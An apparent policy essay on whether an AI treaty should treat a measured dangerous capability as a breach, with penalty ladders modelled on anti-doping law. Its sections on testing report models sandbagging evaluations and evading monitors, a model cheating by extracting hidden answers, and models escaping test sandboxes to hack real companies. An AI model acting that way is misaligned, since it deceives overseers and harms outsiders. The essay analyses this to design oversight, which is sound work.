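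California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the framework, follow it or report a critical safety incident. The statute does not require intent for these violations, and the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

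It treats false statements differently. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, and a later test shows that it can. If the company had tested the model properly and believed the result, it has not broken this rule. This is more forgiving than the Code, because honesty and care determine whether there was a violation at all.

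Both laws regulate what developers do about dangerous models, but neither forbids developing a model that reaches a given level of capability. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how legislators would treat a developer that crossed a forbidden threshold by accident.

They also show how one case could have different outcomes under a national law and a treaty. Suppose an EU country had promised in a treaty that no model on its territory would exceed a capability threshold, and a careful provider's model exceeded it. The country could be in breach of the treaty even if the Commission had no grounds to fine the provider under Article 101. The government could not cite the absence of a fine as a defence, for the same reason that Germany could not cite its neutrality orders. It would need separate legal powers to make the provider withdraw a model built without negligence.

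The table compares the rules by what triggers a breach and what difference fault makes.

| Rule | What triggers the breach | Is fault needed? | What fault changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty obligation of result | The state does not bring about the result | No, unless the treaty requires it | Little; the state must end the breach and repair any damage |
| Treaty obligation of due diligence | The state does not take the measures in its power | Lack of care, but not intent | Whether there is a breach |
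| Kyoto emission target | Measured emissions exceed the country's allowance | No | Nothing; the penalty is 1.3 tonnes per excess tonne |
| Paris duty to submit a national target | The country does not submit one | No | Little, as for other obligations of result |
| Paris duty to pursue that target | The country does not make its best efforts | Lack of care, but not intent | Whether there is a breach |
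| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The provider does not carry out its duties; exceeding 10^25 operations is not itself a breach | Intent or negligence, for a fine | Whether the Commission can impose a fine |
| California's SB 53, framework and incident reports | The developer does not publish or follow its framework, or does not report an incident | None stated | Not specified; the penalty depends on severity |
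| California's SB 53, false statements | The developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes; a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt | Whether there is a violation |

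## Whether a measured capability alone should breach an AI treaty

Suppose a treaty bans the capability to hack networks, and its drafters agree on a test in which a score of 100 marks the threshold. They could define a breach in three ways.

Under a **measurement rule**, a government breaches the treaty if a model trained on its territory scores 100 or more, regardless of what the developer intended or how careful it was. This is the closest equivalent to Article 2.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code.

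Under a **fault rule**, the same score is a breach only if the developer, or the government supervising it, meant to reach the capability or was careless about the risk.

Under a **stop-and-report rule**, the score is not a breach, but it triggers a deadline. Within 72 hours, for example, the developer must stop training and using the model, secure it and report the score to its government, which must inform the other parties. The government is in breach if any of these steps is missed, whatever the reason.

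Treating a measured capability alone as a breach is the simplest rule. Other governments can establish a breach without investigating a foreign company, and a sympathetic explanation can't delay the finding. If a model could shut down hospitals, their owners would care much more about whether it existed than about why it did. The rule also fits the default in international law, under which a breach normally doesn't require intent.

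The best argument for the fault rule is that governments, especially those with the most AI developers, may refuse to sign a treaty they could break by accident. Other governments also learn more from a finding of breach if it separates countries that supervised their companies badly from countries that were unlucky.

The stop-and-report rule requires only what a developer can do. A developer can't guarantee that its next model will score below 100, but it can promise to stop if the model reaches 100. Other governments would also hear about a dangerous model within days, while an inquiry into fault might take a year.

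### Do the reasons from sport carry over?

Sports bodies argued for strict liability because intent is hard to prove, an accidental advantage still harms rivals, and strict rules make people more careful.

An athlete may leave no evidence of what she intended, whereas an AI developer produces training plans, forecasts, test results and thousands of messages. But a foreign government usually can't get these records. A treaty could deal with this without making a measured capability a breach in itself. It could presume fault, as the Aanes panel did, and let the developer's government use the records to rebut the presumption.

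The argument from fairness to rivals carries over more strongly. A country that acquires a forbidden hacking capability by accident has the same advantage as one that sought it, and its neighbours face the same danger. But this mainly supports taking the model out of use, much as disqualification takes away a medal, and the stop-and-report rule also takes the model out of use. Neither rule removes the advantage completely, because the developer's staff still know how they trained the model.

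The best argument for the measurement rule is the one about care. In Shavell's analysis, strict liability makes people consider whether an activity is worth its risk, as well as how carefully to carry it out. A government facing a breach for any score over 100 might stop its companies from training models that could come close. But this works only if developers can estimate the risk before training and a model that crosses the threshold is likely to be found.

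### What developers can foresee

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's account of its tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

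Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had almost never turned a software flaw into a working attack on its own. In one experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model produced 181 working attacks.

Anthropic had no treaty breach to excuse when it published this, so the statement is better evidence than the same words from a government defending itself. But a developer can foresee a skill it doesn't train for. According to the same account, the improvements that help a model repair software also help it attack software, so a company that trains a model for repair should expect some skill at attack.

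AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The score of OpenAI's models on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

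A developer in 2026 can predict that its next model will probably be better at hacking, but how much better is much harder to predict. The developer is like an athlete who knows that supplements are sometimes contaminated but not whether a particular tub is. Under the fault rule, it could not claim that the result was a complete surprise, but it might still show that it had taken reasonable care.

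Research on forecasting AI capabilities is improving. Developers often train a series of small models and extrapolate from their scores to a large one. This fails when all the small models score close to zero, because there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the small models help, such as part of a worked solution. They measured how scores rose with model size and the amount of help, fitted one curve to the results, and used it to predict how a large model would do without help.

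In one test, researchers used models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power to forecast how well it would do on a set of school maths problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of them. The new method's forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

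The larger these errors are, the further below the threshold a developer would have to aim under the measurement rule. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, the treaty's threshold is a score of 60%, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of crossing it. With a median error of 4.3 points, the developer could aim for a score of about 50%. With a median error of 21 points, it would have to aim for about 9%, which would rule out most useful models.

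The smaller error is probably too optimistic for a treaty on hacking. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their method on questions with known answers. They expect it to work for long tasks in which a model acts on its own, but have not tested it on them. Most forecasts also leave out the later stages of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar computing power can differ widely because of what developers do to them afterwards. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reliably predicting performance on practical tasks "remains a challenge".

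### What counts as having the capability

Testosterone in a swimmer's urine is there before a laboratory tests for it, but a model's ability shows up only when someone gives it a task, and the score depends on how they give it.

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

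| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, the model would have been in breach under two of the three scoring rules. Even the lowest estimate's interval runs from well below 24 hours to well above it.

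Drafters would have to decide in advance whether a model that cheats on a capability test has passed it, and the answer depends on what they want to prevent. If the treaty limits the ability to carry out long research projects, cheating should count as failure because the model hasn't done the research. But if the treaty limits hacking ability, a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown some of the forbidden ability.

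A model's measured capability depends as much on the software around it, called a harness, as on the scoring. The harness passes the task to the model, carries out its actions and controls what information the model retains. In September 2026, the foundation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% with a standard harness that let the model carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its private reasoning between moves.

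Other settings changed the result too. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

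Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW made the same mistake, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Governments in a dispute would have stronger reasons to choose whichever figure suited them.

A treaty could define the capability as what a model can do under one fixed procedure, with a named harness, level of effort and scoring rule. Developers would then know in advance what counts as a breach, as the panel in Quigley's case thought athletes should. But an attacker could use a better harness, so a model that passed the official test might still be able to break into the network.

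A treaty could instead count whatever anyone can get the model to do. That is closer to the real danger, but if a measured capability alone is a breach, a stranger who publishes a better harness could put a government in breach although nobody has changed the model. This differs from retesting an old urine sample with a better method, which finds a drug that was there all along. Part of the model's new ability comes from the stranger's software.

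A reasonable compromise would be to require testing with both the official harness and the developer's own best settings, count the higher score, and update the procedure every year. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. The parties should still expect some models to cross the threshold after release, which makes it harder to defend treating the score alone as a breach.

### Models that underperform in tests

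Models may also score below their real ability, a problem researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A treaty threshold is such a restriction, and the training data of future models may well mention it.

Developers can also tell a model to do badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit a particular score on a test of general knowledge and compared the results with the models' normal scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such requests.

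Inspectors may not notice when a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this on request without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results therefore show that a dishonest developer could hide a capability, but they are much weaker evidence that Astra would hide one without being told to.

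A model can underperform selectively on tests only if it can recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of AI conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. The models' ability to tell the difference when asked doesn't establish that they would act on it.

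Some models mention, unasked, that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of deception and sabotage it found were not substantial evidence about how well Astra would behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a model's behaviour for a similar reason.

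A treaty inspector might also have to report a test as inconclusive. Under the measurement rule, such a test can't establish a breach, so a developer would benefit from a model that made itself hard to test. Under the stop-and-report rule, the parties could agree that an inconclusive test also starts the time limit for stopping and reporting.

Sandbagging and weak harnesses both lower scores, so a high score that other testers can reproduce is much better evidence than a low one. It isn't conclusive, because a model may have cheated or seen the questions in training. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, this concern led it to build a new one from recently disclosed flaws. Still, if a treaty relies on scores, its parties have more reason to trust those that show a dangerous capability than those that show none.

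### How often a compliant model would fail

Even a test run honestly has random error. Suppose the treaty's threshold is 100 points and the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model whose true level is 90 complies with the treaty, but about 16% of the time the error will add at least 10 points and bring its score to 100 or more.

The parties could require two independent tests to agree. The chance that both are wrong is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5%. They could instead keep a single test and add a margin, so that only a score of 110 counts as a breach. The table gives the chance that each approach produces a finding of breach.

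| True level of the model | One test, 100 or more | Two tests, both 100 or more | One test, 110 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 16% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 110 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 120 | 98% | 95% | 84% |

Both safeguards protect the model at 90 about equally well, but the margin misses more real breaches. For a model at 110, a single test misses the breach 16% of the time, two tests miss it 29% of the time, and the margin misses it half the time. A second test is therefore a better safeguard for compliant governments than a margin, if the parties can afford it.

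The two tests must also be independent. If both use the same weak harness, or the same questions from the model's training data, they will tend to make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance of wrongly flagging the model at 90 rises from 2.5% to about 6%.

An error of 10% is also optimistic. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours implies that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the estimate by roughly 1.7, if the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale. With a test that imprecise, a model at 90% of the threshold would test above the threshold about 42% of the time. Two independent tests would both wrongly put it above the threshold in about 18% of cases.

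WADA can treat a single laboratory finding as a violation partly because its laboratories follow detailed standards and a second bottle of the athlete's sample can be tested to check the first. Tests of AI capabilities do not yet have standards or checks close to these.

### What each rule does to testing

Under the measurement rule, each extra test raises the chance of a breach. If any score of 100 or more is a breach, a model with a true level of 90 has a 16% chance of failing one test but a 58% chance of failing at least one of five. A conscientious developer that tests often is therefore more likely to put its government in breach than one that tests once.

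The Code deals with a similar problem by starting the ban for refusing a test at four years, the same as for testosterone. This works because a testing officer is there to see the athlete refuse. But AI developers do much of their own testing, and outsiders may never learn which tests they left out.

Suppose a developer cares only about penalties, and nobody would find out about a capability without a proper test. The developer will avoid the test when *qA* is less than *pB*, where *A* is the penalty for avoiding the test, *B* is the penalty for a breach, *p* is the chance that the test would show a breach, and *q* is the chance that inspectors discover the avoidance. In sport, *q* is close to 1, so equal penalties are enough to deter avoidance. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 10%, the penalty for avoiding the test has to be at least three times the penalty for a breach.

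A developer could also run the official harness at low reasoning effort, the setting at which Astra scored 17.5%, and claim to have met its obligations. Like an athlete who misses tests and appears disorganised, it would be harder to punish than a developer that refused testing. The treaty would have to specify the effort required, and inspectors would need to run some of the tests themselves.

More testing has its own dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Unlike collecting urine samples, testing a model's full hacking ability can harm outsiders, so a treaty that required it would also need strict rules on isolating the model.

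If the fault rule counts only intent, a developer is safest when it doesn't know what its models can do. It has a reason to cancel forecasting studies and skip difficult tests, because a warning from either would turn an accident into a knowing breach.

Treating negligence as a breach too would remove much of a developer's incentive not to look, since choosing not to look would be careless. But it would leave a reason to avoid written records. If an engineer writes a memo warning that the next model may cross the threshold, the memo helps her colleagues prevent that, but it becomes the best evidence against them if they fail. Managers might therefore prefer her to raise the matter in person. If the treaty instead presumed fault and required the developer to prove it had taken care, records would help its defence, although it would then have a reason to write flattering ones.

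Outside evaluators alone don't solve this. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty that depends on proof of fault would have to override such agreements for its own inspectors.

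The stop-and-report rule reduces both incentives without eliminating them. A high score leads to a delay rather than a breach. If the delay harms the developer a tenth as much as the penalty for a breach, then in the example above the penalty for avoiding a test needs to be only three-tenths of *B*, so a penalty equal to *B* would be more than enough. The memo is also less dangerous to its author, because a breach depends on whether the company stopped and reported on time, which inspectors can establish without the memo.

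### Stopping and reporting in practice

OpenAI did something close to this with Astra in August 2026. Its framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra having reached this level. It based that conclusion on tests from the previous few days and on expert judgment.

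OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

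A breach would be hard to date under the measurement rule. It could have occurred when training gave Astra the capability, when the first tests raised the possibility, or more than three weeks later, when OpenAI was confident. A stop-and-report rule can apply as soon as the developer cannot rule out the capability, before anyone has confirmed it.

A rule that only requires developers to pause can also use a lower trigger. If a score of 90 obliges them to stop, a single test with the 10-point error will catch a model at 110 about 98% of the time, compared with 84% if the trigger is 100. Half of the developers with models at 90 will stop unnecessarily, but they can resume after a second test clears their models. Governments may tolerate a false alarm that delays work by a few weeks, but few would accept one that puts them in breach of a treaty.

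In the Astra case, OpenAI chose which work to pause and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It restarted a large training run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. This was consistent with the company's framework, which allows a Critical model under sufficient safeguards. Under a treaty that forbids the capability, someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the model could continue to exist. One company's voluntary disclosure is also weak evidence of how a government would behave if it wanted the capability and hoped to keep it secret.

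The most serious objection to the stop-and-report rule is that it excuses the first crossing. A government could have a company train a forbidden model on purpose, report it on time as an accident, and keep what the engineers had learned. Even if it did this every year, it would never be in breach. The treaty therefore needs a separate ban on deliberately developing the capability. Breach of that ban would require proof of intent, as attempted use does under the Code. Repeated reports of accidents would be good evidence of intent.

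The treaty also needs a deadline after which a government is liable regardless of fault. Suppose independent testers confirm the score within 30 days and the parties then require the developer to delete the model. If the model still exists a month later, the government should be in breach, whatever it intended and however careful its developer was during training. Strict liability is easy to defend at that point because everyone knows about the capability and the government can comply by having the model deleted.

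## Matching the consequence to the developer's diligence

Even if the drafters agree that a confirmed score of 100 on the hacking test means a model has crossed the threshold, whatever its developer intended, they still have to decide what happens to the model and to the developer. In sport, an athlete loses her result because of the violation, while her ban depends on her fault. A treaty could divide the consequences in the same way.

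### Measures that need no fault

Any score of 100 or more should trigger the steps in the stop-and-report rule, however careful the developer was. Securing the model means protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from being copied. Independent testers should then repeat the test.

A model stolen from a careful developer can do as much damage as one stolen from a careless developer. These measures reduce the danger, much as disqualification removes an athlete's advantage, and both can apply even when no one is at fault.

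Companies and regulators already use similar measures. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, without anyone first having to find that an engineer made a mistake. The European Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 include access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act requires intent or negligence for fines.

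A halt before the retest is closer to an athlete's provisional suspension than to disqualification. If the swimmer's B sample does not confirm the A sample, she can no longer be suspended for presence. She can also ask for the suspension to end early if she is likely to be cleared. WADA defines "likely" as slightly less than a balance of probability, but requires concrete evidence. A treaty could use the same standard to let a developer resume work early, for example if it can show that the test questions were in the model's training data. Deleting the model after a retest confirms the first result would be the equivalent of disqualification.

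These measures can still hurt a blameless developer badly. If a model earns $20 million a day, a 30-day halt costs $600 million, which may be more than any fine. The treaty should therefore give the testers a short deadline and let the developer keep its other models running.

### A ladder from utmost caution to deliberate breach

The ladder of penalties below is an illustration with invented figures, and no treaty uses it. The penalty is a training ban, a period in which the developer may not start a training run above a size the treaty sets. I chose a ban over a fine because a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and fining a government laboratory would only move public money around.

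| Level of fault | What the developer did | Training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Utmost caution | Took every reasonable precaution and stopped as soon as it had reason to | None |
| Minor lapse | Took sound precautions, with a small gap that barely raised the risk | Reprimand to 2 months |
| Carelessness | Left out a precaution that a competent developer would have taken | 2 to 6 months |
| Recklessness | Knew of a significant risk of crossing the threshold and disregarded it | 6 to 12 months |
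| Deliberate breach | Meant to cross the threshold, or knew it had and carried on | 12 to 24 months |

Concealment can add as much as 12 months. The periods are shorter than in sport because AI develops so quickly that a four-year training ban would probably put a company out of business.

The ladder separates recklessness from intent, which the World Anti-Doping Code treats alike when it sets the starting ban. A panel that has a developer's plans, budgets and forecasts has a better chance of telling the two apart than a panel judging an athlete.

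The drafters should not copy the Code's definition of No Fault, which requires that the athlete did not suspect the violation. A developer that forecasts a 5% chance of crossing the threshold does suspect it, so an honest forecast would rule out a finding of utmost caution. Developers would soon stop writing honest forecasts. It would be better to judge a developer by what it did about the risk. The treaty might allow training runs with a forecast chance of up to 5%, as long as the developer tests often enough to stop in time.

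The panel could then follow the method in Cilic's case. It would choose the level based on the developer's precautions, then the number of months based on the developer's circumstances, such as its size and experience.

### The records that would show care

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's voluntary code on AI safety and security, requires each company that signs it to estimate, for every risk the company has divided into tiers, when it reasonably expects to have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the company's framework, including the estimate, within five business days of the framework's confirmation. A forecast filed this way is much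 better evidence than one a company finds in its own files after an accident. But a treaty would also need a forecast for each large training run, because a company-wide estimate may be too vague to show whether the company should have started a particular run.

Under the same EU code, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life at points fixed in advance, such as after a given amount of time or training computation. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market. METR (2025) includes similar trigger points in a framework text, along with safety margins and strong elicitation. Because the schedule is set in advance, a panel can see which tests the developer missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer that relied on one low score should not count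 as having taken utmost caution.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares company policies with the EU code's requirement that decisions to develop, release or use a model depend on whether its risks are acceptable. A stopping rule that names a score and the person who must stop the run is much easier to check than a general promise to weigh risks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, including when it has a significant lead, but the delay can end if it loses that lead. Anthropic argues that one company's pause may let less careful rivals set the pace. That argument would be much weaker under a treaty that also bound the rivals, so the treaty should not let a developer make its delay conditional on keeping a lead.

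A sample framework from METR requires developers to protect model weights to at least Security Level 3 on the research organisation RAND's scale. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The framework also calls for encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored staff access. Anthropic's policy recommends roughly Level 4, which is meant to stop most state attacks, for models that could replace scarce experts in making new biological weapons. A developer near a treaty's threshold should probably meet the higher standard, because it has most reason to fear theft by a foreign government.

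Existing deadlines for disclosure vary widely. EU rules allow two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than its earlier models. Thirty days may be reasonable for a public analysis but is much too long for a first warning to other governments. Under the ladder, a developer must at least report on time, and reporting late can raise its level of fault.

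### How a lack of care leaves a record

Two disclosures in 2026 suggest what evidence a panel might have. They concern models that got out of their test environments, so they do not show how a developer would behave after crossing a treaty threshold.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

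Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by verifying every possible route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. A panel could decide, for each of these checks, whether a competent developer would have made it in April, when the earliest incident happened. It would have to be careful about hindsight, since a check can look obvious once everyone knows what went wrong.

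Anthropic responded quickly once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July. But the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. Probably nobody would have found it without saved transcripts.

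The transcripts also help a panel judge whether better monitoring would have worked. In the four runs against one organisation, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack. Somebody reading the logs at the time would have had reason to stop it.

Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Anthropic's disclosure was the second of its kind by a major AI company in July, after OpenAI's about Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. A panel could use a statement like that to identify the gap in monitoring, then ask whether the company had good reasons for leaving it.

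Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither company faced a treaty penalty. Anthropic says it followed a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff analyse a failure without looking for someone to punish. If every admitted mistake could add months to a training ban, companies would probably report fewer missed checks. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A treaty should adopt the same principle and let panels rely on the underlying logs, so that a candid report does not by itself prove fault.

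### Who has to prove what

Once a retest confirms the score, the developer should have to prove that it was careful, because it holds the records. The Code places the burden of proof on athletes for a similar reason. The case is stronger for developers, because a company can keep better records of a training run than an athlete can of her meals.

In the illustration, the developer would start with a six-month training ban, the top of the range for carelessness. It could reduce the ban by showing that it had probably taken better precautions. To lengthen the ban, inspectors would have to prove recklessness or intent to the panel's comfortable satisfaction.

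This is closer to how the Code treats specified substances than to how it treats steroids, for which it presumes intent. Hacking skill can come from general improvements in coding, as Anthropic reported of Mythos Preview, so a high score is weak evidence that the developer sought that skill. Presuming intent would therefore penalize too many developers whose models acquired it by accident.

A developer that has not kept the required records, or refuses to hand them over, should start at 12 months and have to disprove recklessness. Otherwise, a company with damaging forecasts would have an incentive to delete them. The EU code's drafters give another reason to require records in advance: the relevant information may already be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

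### When nobody can explain the capability

A developer may be unable to explain how its model gained a new capability, just as an athlete may be unable to explain how a steroid entered their body. The developer can know exactly which data it used and how long it trained the model, and still not know which part of the training produced the capability.

For an athlete, proof of the source usually decides the case. But a panel can judge a developer's precautions even if no scientist can explain the result. It can check whether the developer made a reasonable forecast, tested on schedule and stopped on time. The treaty should therefore not require proof of a source. Developers with good records would then not need an equivalent of the Code's "narrowest of corridors", the exception for athletes who can disprove intent only through science.

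A narrow exception would still be useful for a developer that lost its records through no fault of its own, for instance because an attacker destroyed its archive. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which can help to date the change, as an athlete's earlier samples can. Suppose one checkpoint scores 62, the next scores 103, and independent testers find no hacking exercises in the training data used between them. That would support the developer's claim that it neither intended nor foresaw the capability.

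The evidence would rarely be conclusive, since a developer could deliberately improve a model's hacking by training it heavily on ordinary code. Checkpoints are also easy to fake afterwards. A developer should be able to rely on them only if it gave inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one during training, so that the inspectors could detect later changes. If the developer satisfied the panel, its ban would fall from 12 months to six, but no further. The Code's exception has a similar limit.

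### Four cases

In each case, a developer can shorten its training ban by up to half if it discloses what it did before anyone else knows, or by a quarter if it promptly accepts the penalty after inspectors confront it. These figures are illustrative. As with an athlete's early confession, the larger reduction shrinks if inspectors would probably have found out anyway.

#### An unforeseen jump

A developer files a forecast that its next model will score about 70, with a 5% chance of reaching 100. It tests the model after each tenth of training. The last three scores are 61, 66 and 104. The developer stops the run the same afternoon, secures the weights and tells its government the next morning. A retest gives 107.

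The developer used utmost caution, so it gets no training ban and no discount applies. If it had hidden the score and continued, the accident would have become a deliberate breach with concealment, punishable by a training ban of up to 36 months. Even with a 10% chance of being caught, its expected ban would have been up to 3.6 months.

The developer still has to delete the model, and it might be tempted to stay quiet to avoid losing an expensive training run. The treaty can reduce that temptation by letting the developer keep the checkpoint that scored 66, once testers have confirmed the score, much as an athlete found to bear No Fault keeps her unaffected results.

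#### A skipped test

Another developer plans four tests and skips the third because its staff are busy with a product launch. The fourth test gives a score of 108. The developer had no particular reason to expect this, but a competent company would have made time for the test or paused the run. The panel finds the developer careless and imposes four months.

The developer has to report the score, but it might hope that nobody notices the missing test. If it discloses the missing test when no inspection is due, the full discount cuts its ban to two months. If inspectors are coming the next week to compare the test plan with the logs, a discount of a quarter would be generous, and the ban would be three months.

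The result could change if the second score was 94 and a manager messaged her staff to skip the third test because it might stop the run. That would be reckless, and ten months would be reasonable, or five with the full discount.

#### An outsider's fine-tuning, or theft

A third developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. Six months later, an outsider fine-tunes the model, training it further on hacking exercises, and it scores 103. The outsider has deliberately crossed the threshold and should answer for that. The original developer's fault depends on what it did before publication. If specialists had tried to fine-tune the model for hacking and could not raise its score above 80, the developer should face no ban. If nobody had tried, the panel could find the developer careless and ban it for five months.

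Self-reporting helps the developer very little if the outsider has already published the altered model. If the developer finds the altered model first and warns the inspectors, its ban could fall to two and a half months. Neither the developer nor the inspectors can recall every copy, so the measures that apply without fault work badly here. Developers should therefore have to take more care before releasing weights than before offering a model through a service they can switch off.

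If thieves copy the weights and do the fine-tuning, the sanction should depend on how well the developer protected them. A company that met the required security standard and lost its model to a foreign intelligence service should face no ban. If a former contractor got in through an account that nobody had closed, five months would again be reasonable. WADA similarly distinguishes between a drink spiked by an athlete's rival and one spiked by someone she trusted with it. Outsiders often can't detect a theft, so a developer that reports it at once should get the full reduction and serve two and a half months.

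#### Deliberate training with concealment

The fourth developer plans from the start to reach 120. It gives inspectors results from a weaker version of the model and keeps the real scores on a separate system. It faces a ban of 36 months, 24 for the deliberate breach and 12 for concealment. The ban falls to 27 months if inspectors find the model and the developer promptly accepts the penalty, or to 18 if the developer confesses before anyone suspects it.

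| Case | Level of fault | Training ban | With the full self-reporting discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen jump, reported at once | Utmost caution | None | None |
| Test skipped because staff were busy | Carelessness | 4 months | 2 months |
| Test skipped to avoid a high score | Recklessness | 10 months | 5 months |
| Outsider's fine-tuning that the developer never tested for | Carelessness | 5 months | 2.5 months |
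| Theft through an account left open | Carelessness | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Deliberate training with concealment | Deliberate breach | 36 months | 18 months |

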